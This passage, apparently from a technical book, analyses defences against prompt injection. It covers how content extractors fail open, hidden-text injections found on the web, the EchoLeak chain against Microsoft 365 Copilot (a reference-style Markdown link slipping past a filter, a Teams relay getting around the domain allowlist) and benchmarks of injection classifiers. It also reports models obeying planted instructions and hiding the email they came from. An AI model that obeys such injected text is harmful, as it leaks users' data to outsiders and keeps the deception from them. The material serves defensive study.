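2. It drops blocks whose class or identifier contains a word from a list of unlikely places for an article. The list includes "comment", "disqus" (a popular comment service), "replies", "sidebar" and "footer". A block survives anyway if its name also contains a word from a second list, such as "article", "main" or "content".
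3. It gives points to each remaining paragraph of at least 25 characters, with more for length and for commas, and passes the points up to the blocks that contain the paragraph. A class name such as "article" adds 25 points to a block, and one such as "comment" subtracts 25. Blocks that consist mostly of links lose points.
4. It takes the highest-scoring block as the article, adds neighbouring blocks that also score well, and tidies up the result.
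5. If the result has fewer than 500 characters, it starts again with looser rules. It first stops dropping blocks by name, then stops counting class names in the score, and finally relaxes the tidying.

The second step already has a gap. A block called "comment-content" contains a word from each list, so it stays in.

The retry matters more for security. Suppose a village website posts a 300-character notice about a road closure, and residents argue about it at length underneath. Readability drops the comment block, finds only 300 characters, and tries again with the comment block left in because the text is too short. If the notice still isn't selected, or the total is still too short, the next attempt also removes the penalty for the name "comment". The residents' argument can then be selected as the article because it is long and full of commas. This can happen on any page with a short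 notice and a long discussion, without any special effort by an attacker.

The retry makes sense for its original purpose, Reader View, because readers would rather see too much than a blank screen. Mozilla tells developers to run the output through a separate sanitiser if the page is untrusted, but that advice is about scripts that could run in a browser. Such a sanitiser leaves a plain sentence addressed to an AI model unchanged.

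Trafilatura, a Python library by the linguist Adrien Barbaresi, is popular with researchers who collect text from the web. It has one set of patterns for the names that sites typically give to article blocks and another for comment blocks. It extracts the comments first, then the main text from what remains. By default it includes the comments in its output, which suits a linguist studying online discussion. A developer who wants to keep comments from reaching a language model has to turn them off, and can also choose a stricter "precision" setting, which deletes blocks with comment-like names before the library looks for the article.

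Trafilatura also has fallbacks. When its result looks too short or otherwise doubtful, it can compare that result with the output of two other extractors, one of them a Python version of Readability. A developer who has tuned Trafilatura's rules may therefore receive text that a different program selected.

### When the site changes its layout

Both libraries rely on guesswork because they must work on sites they were not written for. A developer who needs only one site can write exact rules for it, which are more accurate until the site changes.

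A local newspaper might keep each report in a block called "story" and forty reader comments in a block called "comments". One developer's rule deletes "comments" and keeps the rest of the page, another's keeps "story" and deletes the rest, and a third developer applies both rules. The table shows which text, other than menus and advertisements, reaches the model after various changes.

| Change to the site | Delete "comments" | Keep only "story" | Both rules |
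|---|---|---|---|
| None | report | report | report |
| "comments" becomes "reader-voices" | report and 40 comments | report | report |
| "story" becomes "longread" | report | nothing | nothing |
| The "comments" block moves inside "story" | report | report and 40 comments | report |

In the second row, the deletion rule fails open, like the exclusion list for the kettle reviews. It reports no error, because finding nothing to delete is a normal result for an article without comments. Readability's list of names would not help either, because "reader-voices" contains none of the words on it. The comments would stay in and be scored against the report by length and punctuation.

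The keep-only rule fails closed in the third row, and users will soon complain. When the rule finds nothing, a safer fallback than sending the whole page is to report that the page could not be read and alert the developer. Sending the whole page would restore service, but it would also let in all forty comments.

In the fourth row, the keep-only rule lets the comments in because it keeps everything the designers put inside the block. The two rules together still exclude the comments because they depend on different names, but both would fail if a redesign moved the comments and also renamed them.

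Changes in how a page loads can have the same effect. Many sites use JavaScript to add comments after the page opens, and Anthropic's fetch tool does not support pages built this way, so the comments may never reach Claude even if no one has set a rule to exclude them. If the site's developers later include the comments in the original page, perhaps to make it load faster, Claude begins to receive them.

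People who collect data from websites have dealt with silent failures like these for decades. They call a program that extracts fields from one site's pages a *wrapper*. *Wrapper Maintenance* (Lerman, Minton and Knoblock, 2003) describes a system that detected when a wrapper had stopped working. The system learned patterns from correct past output, such as how a street address usually begins and ends, and calculated averages, such as the number of records per page. It then compared new output with both and raised an alarm if the difference was statistically significant.

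The system monitored 27 wrappers for a year and caught 35 of the 37 changes that broke extraction, a recall of 0.95. Its precision was 0.73, so roughly a quarter of its alarms were false. A second program tried to repair broken wrappers by finding the familiar data on the redesigned page. On ten sites, the repaired wrappers reached a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.80.

Websites have changed a lot since then, so these figures are mostly of historical interest. The wrappers also extracted regular items such as addresses and prices, which are easier to recognise than free prose. But the method carries over to the newspaper quite well. If the deletion rule removed about forty comments per page last week and removes none on any page today, something has probably changed. Counting deletions would catch the case in the second row of the table on the first day, but would miss a redesign that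 affected only a few pages.

Newer versions of Anthropic's web tools avoid stored rules by letting Claude write and run a small program that filters each page or set of results before the text enters its context. Because the program is written for the current page, it doesn't go out of date when the site later changes. However, Anthropic presents this as a way to save tokens by keeping only relevant content, and a planted instruction can sit in the middle of a relevant passage. Its ability to block planted instructions would need to be tested separately.

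### Text in the page that people cannot see

The unwanted text discussed so far is visible to anyone who scrolls down the page. A page's source also contains much text that the browser never shows, and a program that reads the source can pass that hidden text to a model.

Some hidden text sits in places that browsers do not display, such as HTML comments, *metadata* for search engines and link previews, and *HTTP headers*, which are short lines of information that a server sends ahead of the page. Other hidden text sits in an ordinary paragraph that the page's style instructions make invisible. The text may have the same colour as the background, be one pixel high, lie beyond the edge of the screen or sit behind a picture. An extractor that ignores the styling will treat this paragraph like any other.

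Web pages sometimes hide text for legitimate reasons, as in menus that stay closed until clicked, so a gate that removes all hidden text will lose some useful content.

Khodayari and colleagues found that about 87% of the injections in their collection were invisible to people, and around 70% were in places that browsers never display. Of the 15,387 injections, 7,887 were in headers, most of them in a made-up field called "X-AI". Injections in headers are the least worrying for a system that passes on only the text of the page, because headers are not part of that text.

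For the 4,608 injections in ordinary page elements, the researchers opened the live pages in a browser in January 2026 and checked whether a person would see the text. In 1,583 cases it had gone since the original crawl, and a small number of pages did not load. Of the rest, 2,703 were hidden and only 236 were visible. The commonest methods were these, and many pages combined several:

- 2,397 used colours with too little contrast
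- 1,860 put another element on top
- 1,802 placed the text outside the visible area
- 1,358 used extremely small type
- 851 shrank the element that held the text to almost nothing
- 281 used the standard settings that tell a browser not to display an element

Extractors tend to check for the last of these. Readability does so in the first step of its procedure, and would have missed most of the others. To catch them, a program has to render the page as a browser does and then work out colours, sizes and positions, which is slow. The researchers gave each page 30 seconds to finish loading, a long wait for someone who wants a summary.

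The contrast figure probably includes some readable text, because the researchers counted anything below a ratio of 4.5 to 1, the usual minimum in accessibility guidelines. Text slightly under that limit is faint but visible. Even so, a gate that dropped hidden text would have removed most of the injections they found, however they were worded.

It would do much less against comments. A site's operator controls the page's styling and can use it to hide text, while a commenter can usually enter only plain text. The forty-first review on the kettle page would be visible to every shopper.

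### How common injections are, and what they ask for

The 1.2 billion addresses in the survey came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They made up about half of its October 2025 edition and covered 24.8 million hosts. Confirmed injections were on 9,676 of these pages, or about 8 in every million, and on about one host in every 87,000. For a wider variety of cases, the survey also included 3,312 injections from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan machines connected to the internet. These came from searches specifically for injection phrases, so only the Common Crawl figures can be used to estimate how common injections are.

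These counts are a lower bound. The search could miss injections with unfamiliar wording or in other languages, and it did not cover text inside images. Common Crawl also has little content from behind logins, such as social media feeds. A malicious site could also show its injection only to AI agents and serve a clean page to everyone else, including the archive's crawler and anyone who checked. The number may have grown since. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found a 32% increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

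Most of the instructions did not try to steal anything. The researchers sorted them by apparent aim, and some had more than one:

| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce rubbish | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Exposing automated visitors | 3,096 |
| Overriding the task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
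| Extracting secrets or hidden instructions | 13 |

The most common template, which appeared 3,504 times, was a request for a string of random numbers. Much of this text looks like site owners trying to disrupt programs that copy their pages. A filter that removes it protects the agent, but may also remove a publisher's objection to having its text reused.

The promotional group is a greater concern for agents that read product pages, because a shopper may never notice that a summary is slightly biased toward one kettle. There were only 13 attempts at theft, but their targets included customer-support agents, which often have access to accounts and internal systems.

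Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of the injections, but this repetition is partly a product of the method, because the researchers found the injections by searching for phrases. It is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that a short list of phrases would make a good filter. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, about 66% already contained an injection then.

### What the model loses when a page becomes plain text

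To test whether these injections work, the researchers took 100 of them and asked 13 models to summarise the pages they came from. Each model received every page in four forms: plain text, the HTML source, the full server response with its headers, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser renders it. People checked the results of all 5,200 runs by hand.

| Form of the page | Model followed the injection | Model failed to produce a usable answer |
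|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML source | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full response | 0.2% | 25.8% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |

Plain text was the riskiest form, probably because a model reading HTML can see that a sentence comes from a hidden block, while in plain text the sentence looks like part of the article. Small models did worst, following 8.0% of the injections in plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. The true effect may be larger than the averages suggest, because converting a page to plain text also removes headers and HTML comments, and with them probably some of the 100 injections.

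The low figures for HTML and full responses are partly misleading, because those forms are so long that some models ran out of context space and failed to answer, which is not the same as resisting an attack. The snapshot offers the best compromise of the four, with few errors and less than a third of the compliance seen with plain text. All of these rates come from a single task without tools, and most of the instructions did not try to persuade the model, so a determined attacker might succeed considerably more often against an agent.

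Commercial models pointed out the injected instruction in about a quarter of their runs, more often than any other group. But in six runs a model identified the instruction as malicious and still followed it, for example by switching to German.

Page extraction removes text that might contain an attack, but it also removes markup that would help a model or a classifier recognise any attack that remains. Developers who want plain text can avoid part of this problem by deleting hidden text first, while the styling that shows it is hidden is still there.

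## The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. Anyone who knows an employee's address can add text to this material by sending an email. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could make Copilot leak the employee's data with a single email. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The researchers named the attack EchoLeak and published it on 11 June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw.

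According to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), titled with the flaw's number in the public register of vulnerabilities, also lists a score of 7.5. These scores estimate how much harm the flaw could do, not how often anyone exploited it.

### How a stranger's email reaches the model

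Outsiders cannot use a company's Copilot, but they can write to people who do. As Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the email reaches the model like this:

1. The email arrives and sits in the inbox.
2. Some time later, the employee asks Copilot an ordinary question, perhaps about parental leave.
3. Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, documents, internal sites and Teams chats through Microsoft Graph, the service that connects them.
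4. It adds the passages that look relevant to the context, next to the question and the earlier conversation.
5. The model writes an answer, and the employee's browser displays it.

The attack fails if the search in the third step does not retrieve the email. Ravia did not know how Copilot's search engine worked, but guessed that it might split long emails into pieces and compare each piece with the question. The test email was therefore long and covered several common workplace topics, with the instructions repeated under each. Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics, though Ravia gives no success rate.

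Copilot's search put a stranger's email into the same context as confidential documents. Anything in that context could leak, including the chat history and the files Copilot had fetched to answer the user's question.

### The classifier on incoming text

Microsoft calls indirect prompt injection a "cross-prompt injection attack", or XPIA. Copilot had XPIA classifiers that were supposed to catch injections before they reached the model. Of the three defences discussed here, only these classifiers screened what entered the context.

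The email never mentioned Copilot, assistants or AI, and its instructions seemed to be meant for the employee, so it got past the classifier. A request that is harmless when a person reads it can be an injection when a model acts on it. But business email is full of instructions, such as a request to send the sales figures by Friday, and a classifier that flagged all of them would block much of the inbox.

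Ravia blames a shortage of training data, because good collections of real injections are scarce and attacks vary widely in topic, tone and language. More data would probably help, but only up to a point, since a classifier can't determine from the email alone who will act on it.

Ravia considers it more telling that the email asked for information from elsewhere in the context, which an outsider's message should not use. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" and proposes that defences look for it. Willison (2025) thinks the pattern is old and needs no new term. The clue may still help a detector, although legitimate emails can also refer to outside information, as when a customer asks for a copy of last month's contract. Aim Security sold a product for detecting scope violations, so it had a commercial interest in the idea.

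### The filter on links in answers

After getting the email into the context, the attacker still had to get the data out. Whoever runs a web server can see the full address of every request, so opening a link with a password at the end of its address sends them the password. To prevent this, Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers before employees could click them.

Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, which has two common ways to write a link. The inline form puts the address in brackets directly after the link's text. The reference form puts a short label there and gives the address on a separate line, like a footnote. Microsoft's filter caught the inline form but missed the reference form, while the software that displayed the answer handled both. The email had Copilot use the reference form, so the filter did not remove the link.

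The filter had the same gap for images. A browser loads an image as soon as it displays the page, so the data could leak without the user clicking anything.

The filter never checked the attacker's address because it did not recognise the text as a link. Like the rule that deletes a page section called "comments", it let the content through when it appeared in a form the developers had not listed. A safer filter would first convert the answer into the structure that the browser displays, then check every address in it, however the model wrote the link.

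### The browser's list of permitted image domains

The last obstacle was the browser's enforcement of the site's *Content Security Policy*, which includes a list of domains from which the page may load images. The browser checks the actual request against this list, so the Markdown trick did not bypass the check, and the browser refused to load an image directly from the attacker's server.

But the list was broad. The version Ravia published has 29 different entries, and 11 of them cover every subdomain of a site. Fourteen entries appear twice, which suggests that nobody had tidied the list for a while. One entry covers all of SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites. Every SharePoint customer gets a subdomain, so an attacker could get an allowed address by signing up.

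Ravia looked for a permitted site that would forward a request. A SharePoint function did this, but only if the employee had first accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Microsoft Teams function required no such step. The browser requested an image from Teams, which the list allowed, and a Teams server then contacted the attacker's address, which contained the data.

The browser enforced the list correctly, but the list controls only the browser's requests, not those that Microsoft's servers send.

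Of the three defenses, only the link filter failed because of format, and its gap is the easiest to close permanently. Fixing the domain list requires finding out what every permitted service can do and checking again whenever one gains a feature. The classifier has no comparable fix, because the attacker can always reword the email.

Copilot also normally cites the emails it used for an answer. The attack email asked the recipient not to mention it, and Copilot did not cite it, so the employee had little chance of tracing an odd answer to that email.

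### What Microsoft fixed and how it describes its defences

Microsoft finished the fix in May 2025, about four months after the flaw was reported, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft applied it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, but does not say how Microsoft checked.

Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University, that Microsoft changed Copilot to strip reference-style links and embedded images from incoming external content. They add that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. Both points are second-hand, because the study relies entirely on public sources.

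In July 2025, a month after the disclosure, Microsoft (2025) published a general account of its defences that does not name EchoLeak. The account divides them into probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. Microsoft combines three main kinds:

- **Prompt Shields** is a classifier trained on known injection techniques in several languages. Microsoft uses it internally and sells it to other developers, whose software must decide what to do when it flags something.
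- **Spotlighting** marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. The software can put random markers around the text, insert a special character between all the words, or convert the text into a code that the model can read. The system prompt then tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text.
- **Fixed rules** block known ways for data to leave, such as certain images and links, and limit which files Copilot may read. Some actions also need a person's approval. Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, for example, but the user has to send it.

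Prompt Shields can keep text out of the context, whereas Spotlighting marks the text but still lets it in, so it relies on the model to follow the warning.

Zarfati (2024) announced both defenses for Microsoft's cloud customers in March 2024, ten months before Aim Labs reported EchoLeak, so neither was a response to it. Microsoft does not say which of them, or which version, was protecting Copilot in January 2025.

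Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where they are possible, but acknowledges that nobody yet has one for detecting injections. It designs its products so that an injection that gets through should do no harm. This is sensible, but EchoLeak also got past two fixed rules. A fixed rule is consistent even when it is wrong, and it guarantees protection only against the routes its developers thought of.

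### Similar gaps in 2026

Researchers disclosed several more Copilot flaws in 2026. Most of them repeat at least one of EchoLeak's gaps on the output side.

| Disclosure | How the instructions got in | How the data got out | Same gap as EchoLeak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copirate 365 | shared document | font loaded by a preview | yes: uncovered format, broad domain list |
| SearchLeak | link to Copilot's search page | image request relayed by Bing | yes: permitted relay |
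| ReLeak, first chain | email | image request relayed by Bing | yes: permitted relay |
| ReLeak, second chain | email | link in a file that Copilot created | partly: a Microsoft service made the request |
| ReLeak, third chain | email | code that Copilot ran | no |

*Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes the closest match to the Markdown gap. A Copilot feature displayed small web pages inside the chat. A filter removed image tags from these pages but left in other elements that can load files from the web. The list of permitted domains was even looser for fonts than for images, so a font request could go straight to Rehberger's server. Microsoft finished the fix on 5 March 2026, nearly five months after the first report.

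Rehberger also found that the permitted domains varied with the product Copilot was running in, such as Word or Excel, so a developer who tests Copilot's output in one product cannot assume that the same protection applies in another. Some of the permitted domains contained what looked like employees' usernames, and Rehberger suspects that employees had added their own domains.

*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack that required the user to click a link to Microsoft's own site. The link could carry instructions in its search field, and Copilot followed them. Screening incoming email would not have stopped this, because the instructions arrived as the user's own query. Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* describes a flaw in the consumer version that an attacker could also exploit with a crafted link.

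The output filter failed to stop SearchLeak because it made the HTML harmless only once the answer was complete. Copilot displays an answer while generating it, so by then the browser had already requested the image. The request went to Bing, whose image search fetched the attacker's address. Bing was already on the list of permitted domains that Ravia published in 2025, so anyone checking that list for other relays after EchoLeak could have found this one.

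On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more attacks that began with an email and needed no click. They were found by the team that had discovered EchoLeak, which was by then part of Cato Networks. Microsoft's injection defences blocked none of them, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). One again used Bing as a relay. The team reported its findings between 29 July and 20 August, after Microsoft had patched SearchLeak, so that patch evidently had not closed every route through Bing.

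A browser's list of image domains cannot stop the other two, because neither depends on displaying an answer. In one, Copilot saved a document containing a link, which Microsoft's background software later followed. In the other, Copilot ran code that escaped the limits on its network access. Microsoft had patched all three by 15 November, and Cato knew of no customers affected.

### The proposed remedies

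Reddy and Gujral recommend several layers of defence and compare them in a table of which measure would stop which step of the attack. They describe some entries as results "in our tests", but they call the table theoretical in its caption and state that they ran no experiments. The table is best read as their expert opinion.

The table also conflicts with the text in places. According to the text, EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses email from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. But in the table, a rule that admits only internal sources by default fails to stop the leak. The text is more convincing here, because instructions in an email cannot affect Copilot if the email never enters its context.

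This rule about senders is their strongest proposal for the input side, because the attacker can't get around it by rewording the email. Like the author lists for GitHub comments, it still lets in an outsider's words when an insider forwards them. It also keeps out outside email that someone in sales may need for almost every question. Reddy and Gujral would let Copilot read outside messages when the user asks for them, which seems a reasonable compromise, but an employee who asks for a summary of the morning's mail would still bring in the attacker's message.

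Their other measures for incoming text are weaker. They suggest wrapping outside text in tags and telling the model not to obey it, but like Spotlighting, this relies on the model to comply. They also suggest detectors for common injection phrases, but EchoLeak's email avoided such phrases. Removing unfamiliar web addresses from incoming mail would have made the attack harder, but it would also remove useful links from customers and suppliers.

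For output, they propose allowing only a small, safe subset of Markdown and dropping everything else. This addresses the format failure directly, because the filter would drop even a notation that nobody had thought of. They also want a short list of permitted domains without wildcards. That list would have blocked the Teams relay only if someone had known to leave Teams off it, so it helps to follow Taler's advice and treat any permitted site that fetches addresses supplied by others as a possible way for data to leave.

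Another proposed defense is for Copilot to ask the user before it contacts an outside address. In EchoLeak, the browser contacted Teams, so a message that named only the immediate destination would have shown a familiar Microsoft domain, and most people would probably have approved the request.

Rehberger points to a measure that Google and OpenAI use. Their assistants open an address on their own only if it is in the company's index of public web pages. An address with a stolen password added to the end would not be in that index. Small amounts of data can still leak, for example through the choice of which public page to open, but large thefts become much harder.

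### What the case can show about failure rates

EchoLeak shows that one email could pass every gate in a widely used product, but it gives almost no information about how often the gates fail. A classifier that stops 99% of injections and one that stops 20% could both have missed this email. Ravia does not report how many wordings the classifier caught before one got through, and Microsoft's July account gives neither a detection rate nor a false-positive rate for Prompt Shields.

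The later disclosures show that the problem was more than a single oversight, but they can't be used to estimate how often such attacks succeed either, because researchers publish the attacks that work and nobody counts the ones they abandoned.

Three gates add far less protection against an attacker who can test each one separately than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. If each gate stopped 90% of attacks and they failed independently, only one attack in a thousand would get through. But Ravia dealt with the gates one at a time and kept each solution while looking for the next. Once the link format and the Teams relay worked, they would have kept working in every email until Microsoft changed something.

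Testing the classifier would require a large set of emails labelled as harmless or malicious. Microsoft has collected malicious examples through LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which more than 800 participants produced over 370,000 prompts to test injection defences. The harmless examples would need to include the requests found in ordinary business email, which companies are reluctant to share.

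## Fifteen small classifiers tested on what agents read

Microsoft's account of its defences gives no error rates for the classifier that EchoLeak got past, but outsiders can measure the error rates of similar, downloadable classifiers from other developers. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen of these on the text that agents receive from their tools. The one that scored best on a well-known benchmark (a public set of test cases) caught almost none of the attacks in another.

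### From a text to a verdict

A small injection classifier is a language model that returns a score instead of writing a reply. Most of the fifteen start from DeBERTa, an open model from Microsoft. Their developers train it further on labelled examples until harmless texts score near 0 and malicious ones near 1. At the gate, the procedure is usually this:

1. The software cuts the text into windows, because most of these models can read only 512 tokens at once, roughly a page of print.
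2. The classifier gives each window a score between 0 and 1.
3. The software takes the highest score as the score of the whole text.
4. If that score is above the threshold, often 0.5, the software drops the text or stops the task and asks a person.

The model card (the maker's description) for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, one of the best-known classifiers, recommends splitting long texts this way. If the kettle page runs to 3,000 tokens, it fills six windows. A cut can split a planted sentence between two windows. To avoid this, sheltron-ai's *prompt-guard-68m* starts a new 1,024-token window every 768 tokens, so each window shares 256 tokens with the next.

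Some classifiers read only the beginning of a text. The sample code in Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* discards everything after the first 512 tokens. On the kettle page, that classifier would check about a sixth of the text and never reach the forty-first review. If the agent then received the whole page, the gate would fail open for the other five sixths, without any error message. If the text is instead split and each piece is scored, one high score is enough to flag the whole text, so a long harmless text has more chances to cause a false alarm.

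The main attraction of these models is speed. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, timed several at about 15 milliseconds per text, against nearly eight seconds for GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, doing the same job. (This is Xiaogeng Liu, not Zhuowen Liu, who ran the 2026 study.)

Developers also have to decide what counts as an attack. Meta counts only text that explicitly tries to override a model's earlier instructions. The first version of Prompt Guard had a wider label for text that might make a model follow instructions by accident, but Meta dropped it as too broad to be useful. The EchoLeak email read like a request to an employee, so it would probably count as harmless under the narrower definition.

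### F1 and the arithmetic of rare attacks

Many developers sum up a classifier's performance with F1, a single number that combines recall and precision. *Recall* is another name for the detection rate, and *precision* is the share of flagged texts that are injections.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect classifier has an F1 of 1, and low precision or low recall reduces the score. Precision depends on the share of test inputs that are attacks, so F1 does too.

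*Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a 2025 comparison by mozilla.ai, tested a classifier from the company deepset on 11,250 emails with attacks and 11,248 harmless prompts. The classifier had a recall of 1.0, a precision of 0.64 and an F1 of 0.78. Those figures imply that it flagged about 56% of the harmless prompts. On 22,550 tables with attacks and the same harmless prompts, its F1 rose to 0.87 because the test had twice as many attacks, not because the classifier flagged fewer harmless prompts.

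In real use, attacks are rare. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 tool outputs, 10 of which contain an injection, and the classifier detects 80% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs.

| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 injected outputs | 8 | 2 |
| 9,990 harmless outputs | about 100 | about 9,890 |

Only 8 of about 108 alarms are real, a precision of about 7%. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a classifier that had an F1 of 0.988 on a test with about as many attacks as harmless texts. They calculated that its precision would also fall to 7% if one text in a thousand were an injection.

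Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about 8 of every million pages on the open web. A classifier with the same error rates would catch about six injections in a million such pages and raise 10,000 false alarms.

A detection rate therefore means little unless the false-positive rate is very low. *PromptShield* (2025) reports that the first Prompt Guard, at its usual threshold, caught 22.8% of attacks and flagged about 3% of harmless texts. It says it is unlikely that any provider would accept blocking 3% of harmless use. Liu compares detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1%, which is probably still lenient to the classifiers.

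False alarms also add up over a task. If an agent reads ten harmless outputs and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance that all ten pass is 0.99^10, or about 90%, so the classifier wrongly stops about 10% of harmless tasks. This assumes that errors are independent, but they often cluster. A classifier that flags one calendar entry will probably flag the next one in the same format. Clustered errors stop fewer tasks overall, but they may stop the same kind of task every time.

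### False alarms set off by single words

Li and Liu traced many false alarms to individual words. "Ignore", for example, is much more common in injections than in ordinary text, so a classifier can label many of its training examples correctly from that word alone. Protect AI's classifier flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning, with most of its attention on "ignore".

To measure the problem, Li and Liu built NotInject, a test set of 339 harmless sentences, so any alarm a classifier raises on it is false. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of injections and in a collection of harmless text, and picked those that ranked much higher among the injections. Three human reviewers and GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, removed words that had little to do with attacks, which left 113 *trigger words*. GPT-4o-mini then wrote the sentences, each with one, two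 or three trigger words, and people checked them.

The first Prompt Guard flagged 99% of the sentences, and Protect AI's classifier flagged 43%.

Li and Liu also proposed a remedy. They trained a classifier and ran it on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an injection, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing the flagged tokens, added them to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch. Its accuracy on NotInject rose from 64% to 87%, and its detection rate on other tests stayed about the same. The retrained classifier is InjecGuard, now better known as PIGuard.

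Newer classifiers' false-positive rates on NotInject vary widely. mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard* lists 3.2% for Prompt Guard 2. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that the safety model Granite flagged 1.8% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. NeuralTrust's *Prompt Guard OSS Small* (2026) reports 33.9% for the company's own classifier and advises operators to reset the threshold using their own traffic.

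Shire and Kim found similar word effects in their simplest classifier. Its weights are easy to inspect because it works from the words and word pairs in a text. The terms that raised the score most included "tool", "internal", "disregard" and "system", which software developers often use in their work.

### Harmless outputs from replayed tool calls

NotInject consists of ordinary sentences, but an agent also reads records, lists and short confirmations from software. To test classifiers on this material, Liu needed tool outputs that were certain to be harmless.

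The tool outputs came from two agent benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and a Slack chat, and τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Both include the correct tool calls for every task. Liu ran those calls without a language model and with nothing planted in the data, then recorded what the tools returned. This gave 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 outputs from 675 τ-bench tasks.

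To produce the injected outputs, Liu planted attacks in the places AgentDojo provides for them and ran the same calls again. Liu labelled an output injected if it differed from its clean version and harmless if it was identical.

Liu had first searched each output for the attack's exact words. AgentDojo inserts line breaks in long text when it formats an output, so the search missed every copy of one attack and labelled those outputs harmless. A classifier that correctly flagged them would have appeared to raise false alarms.

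τ-bench has no built-in places for attacks. Liu put them in product names, which a seller on a marketplace could write, and took the instructions from another benchmark, InjecAgent. A further test used BIPIA, a benchmark that hides attacks in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

In the table below, "blocked" is the share of harmless tasks in which the classifier flagged at least one output at its default threshold. "Caught" is the share of injected texts it flagged after Liu adjusted the threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on that test. All figures are percentages.

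| Classifier | Blocked, AgentDojo | Blocked, τ-bench | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 1.6 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1 | 0.0 | 73.8 | 90.8 | 3.5 |
| Prismor | 17.5 | 67.7 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 2.1 | 0.0 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 3.1 | 0.0 | 61.1 | 21.9 | 4.6 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 60.9 | 60.8 | 31.7 |
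| TestSavant-L | 10.3 | 3.4 | 27.8 | 24.5 | 16.3 |
| JasperLS | 97.9 | 99.6 | 23.4 | 18.7 | 4.9 |
| Sentinel v2 | 7.2 | 1.2 | 20.8 | 68.7 | 20.2 |
| Sheltron | 28.9 | 6.7 | 20.1 | 95.2 | 57.2 |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 53.6 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 2.9 | 36.0 |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 34.0 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 30.1 | 1.4 |
| PIGuard | 59.8 | 20.9 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| ProtectAI v1 | 12.4 | 6.8 | 0.7 | 23.3 | 0.4 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1 | 80.3 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.7 |

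### Why good scores did not carry over

PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its default threshold caught 73.1% of the AgentDojo injections but also flagged 20.0% of the harmless outputs. Many harmless outputs scored as high as the attacks, so a threshold high enough to let them through also let through nearly all the attacks. In one banking task, PIGuard gave a score of 1.00 to a tool's short confirmation that it had updated a password.

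PIGuard was trained specifically to reduce false alarms caused by trigger words. It does well on NotInject, but it still blocked 59.8% of harmless AgentDojo tasks.

ProtectAI v2 blocked even more, at 69.1%. Its model card lists an F1 of 95.5% on 20,000 prompts from datasets it was not trained on. The card's other figures imply that it flagged about 9% of the harmless prompts in that test, which the F1 does not show. In Liu's tests it flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's.

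Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks and blocked almost no tasks. Wolf Defender came close. The two Prompt Guard 2 models caught fewer injections, but they were consistent. They detected between 58% and 69% on the agent benchmarks and blocked very few tasks.

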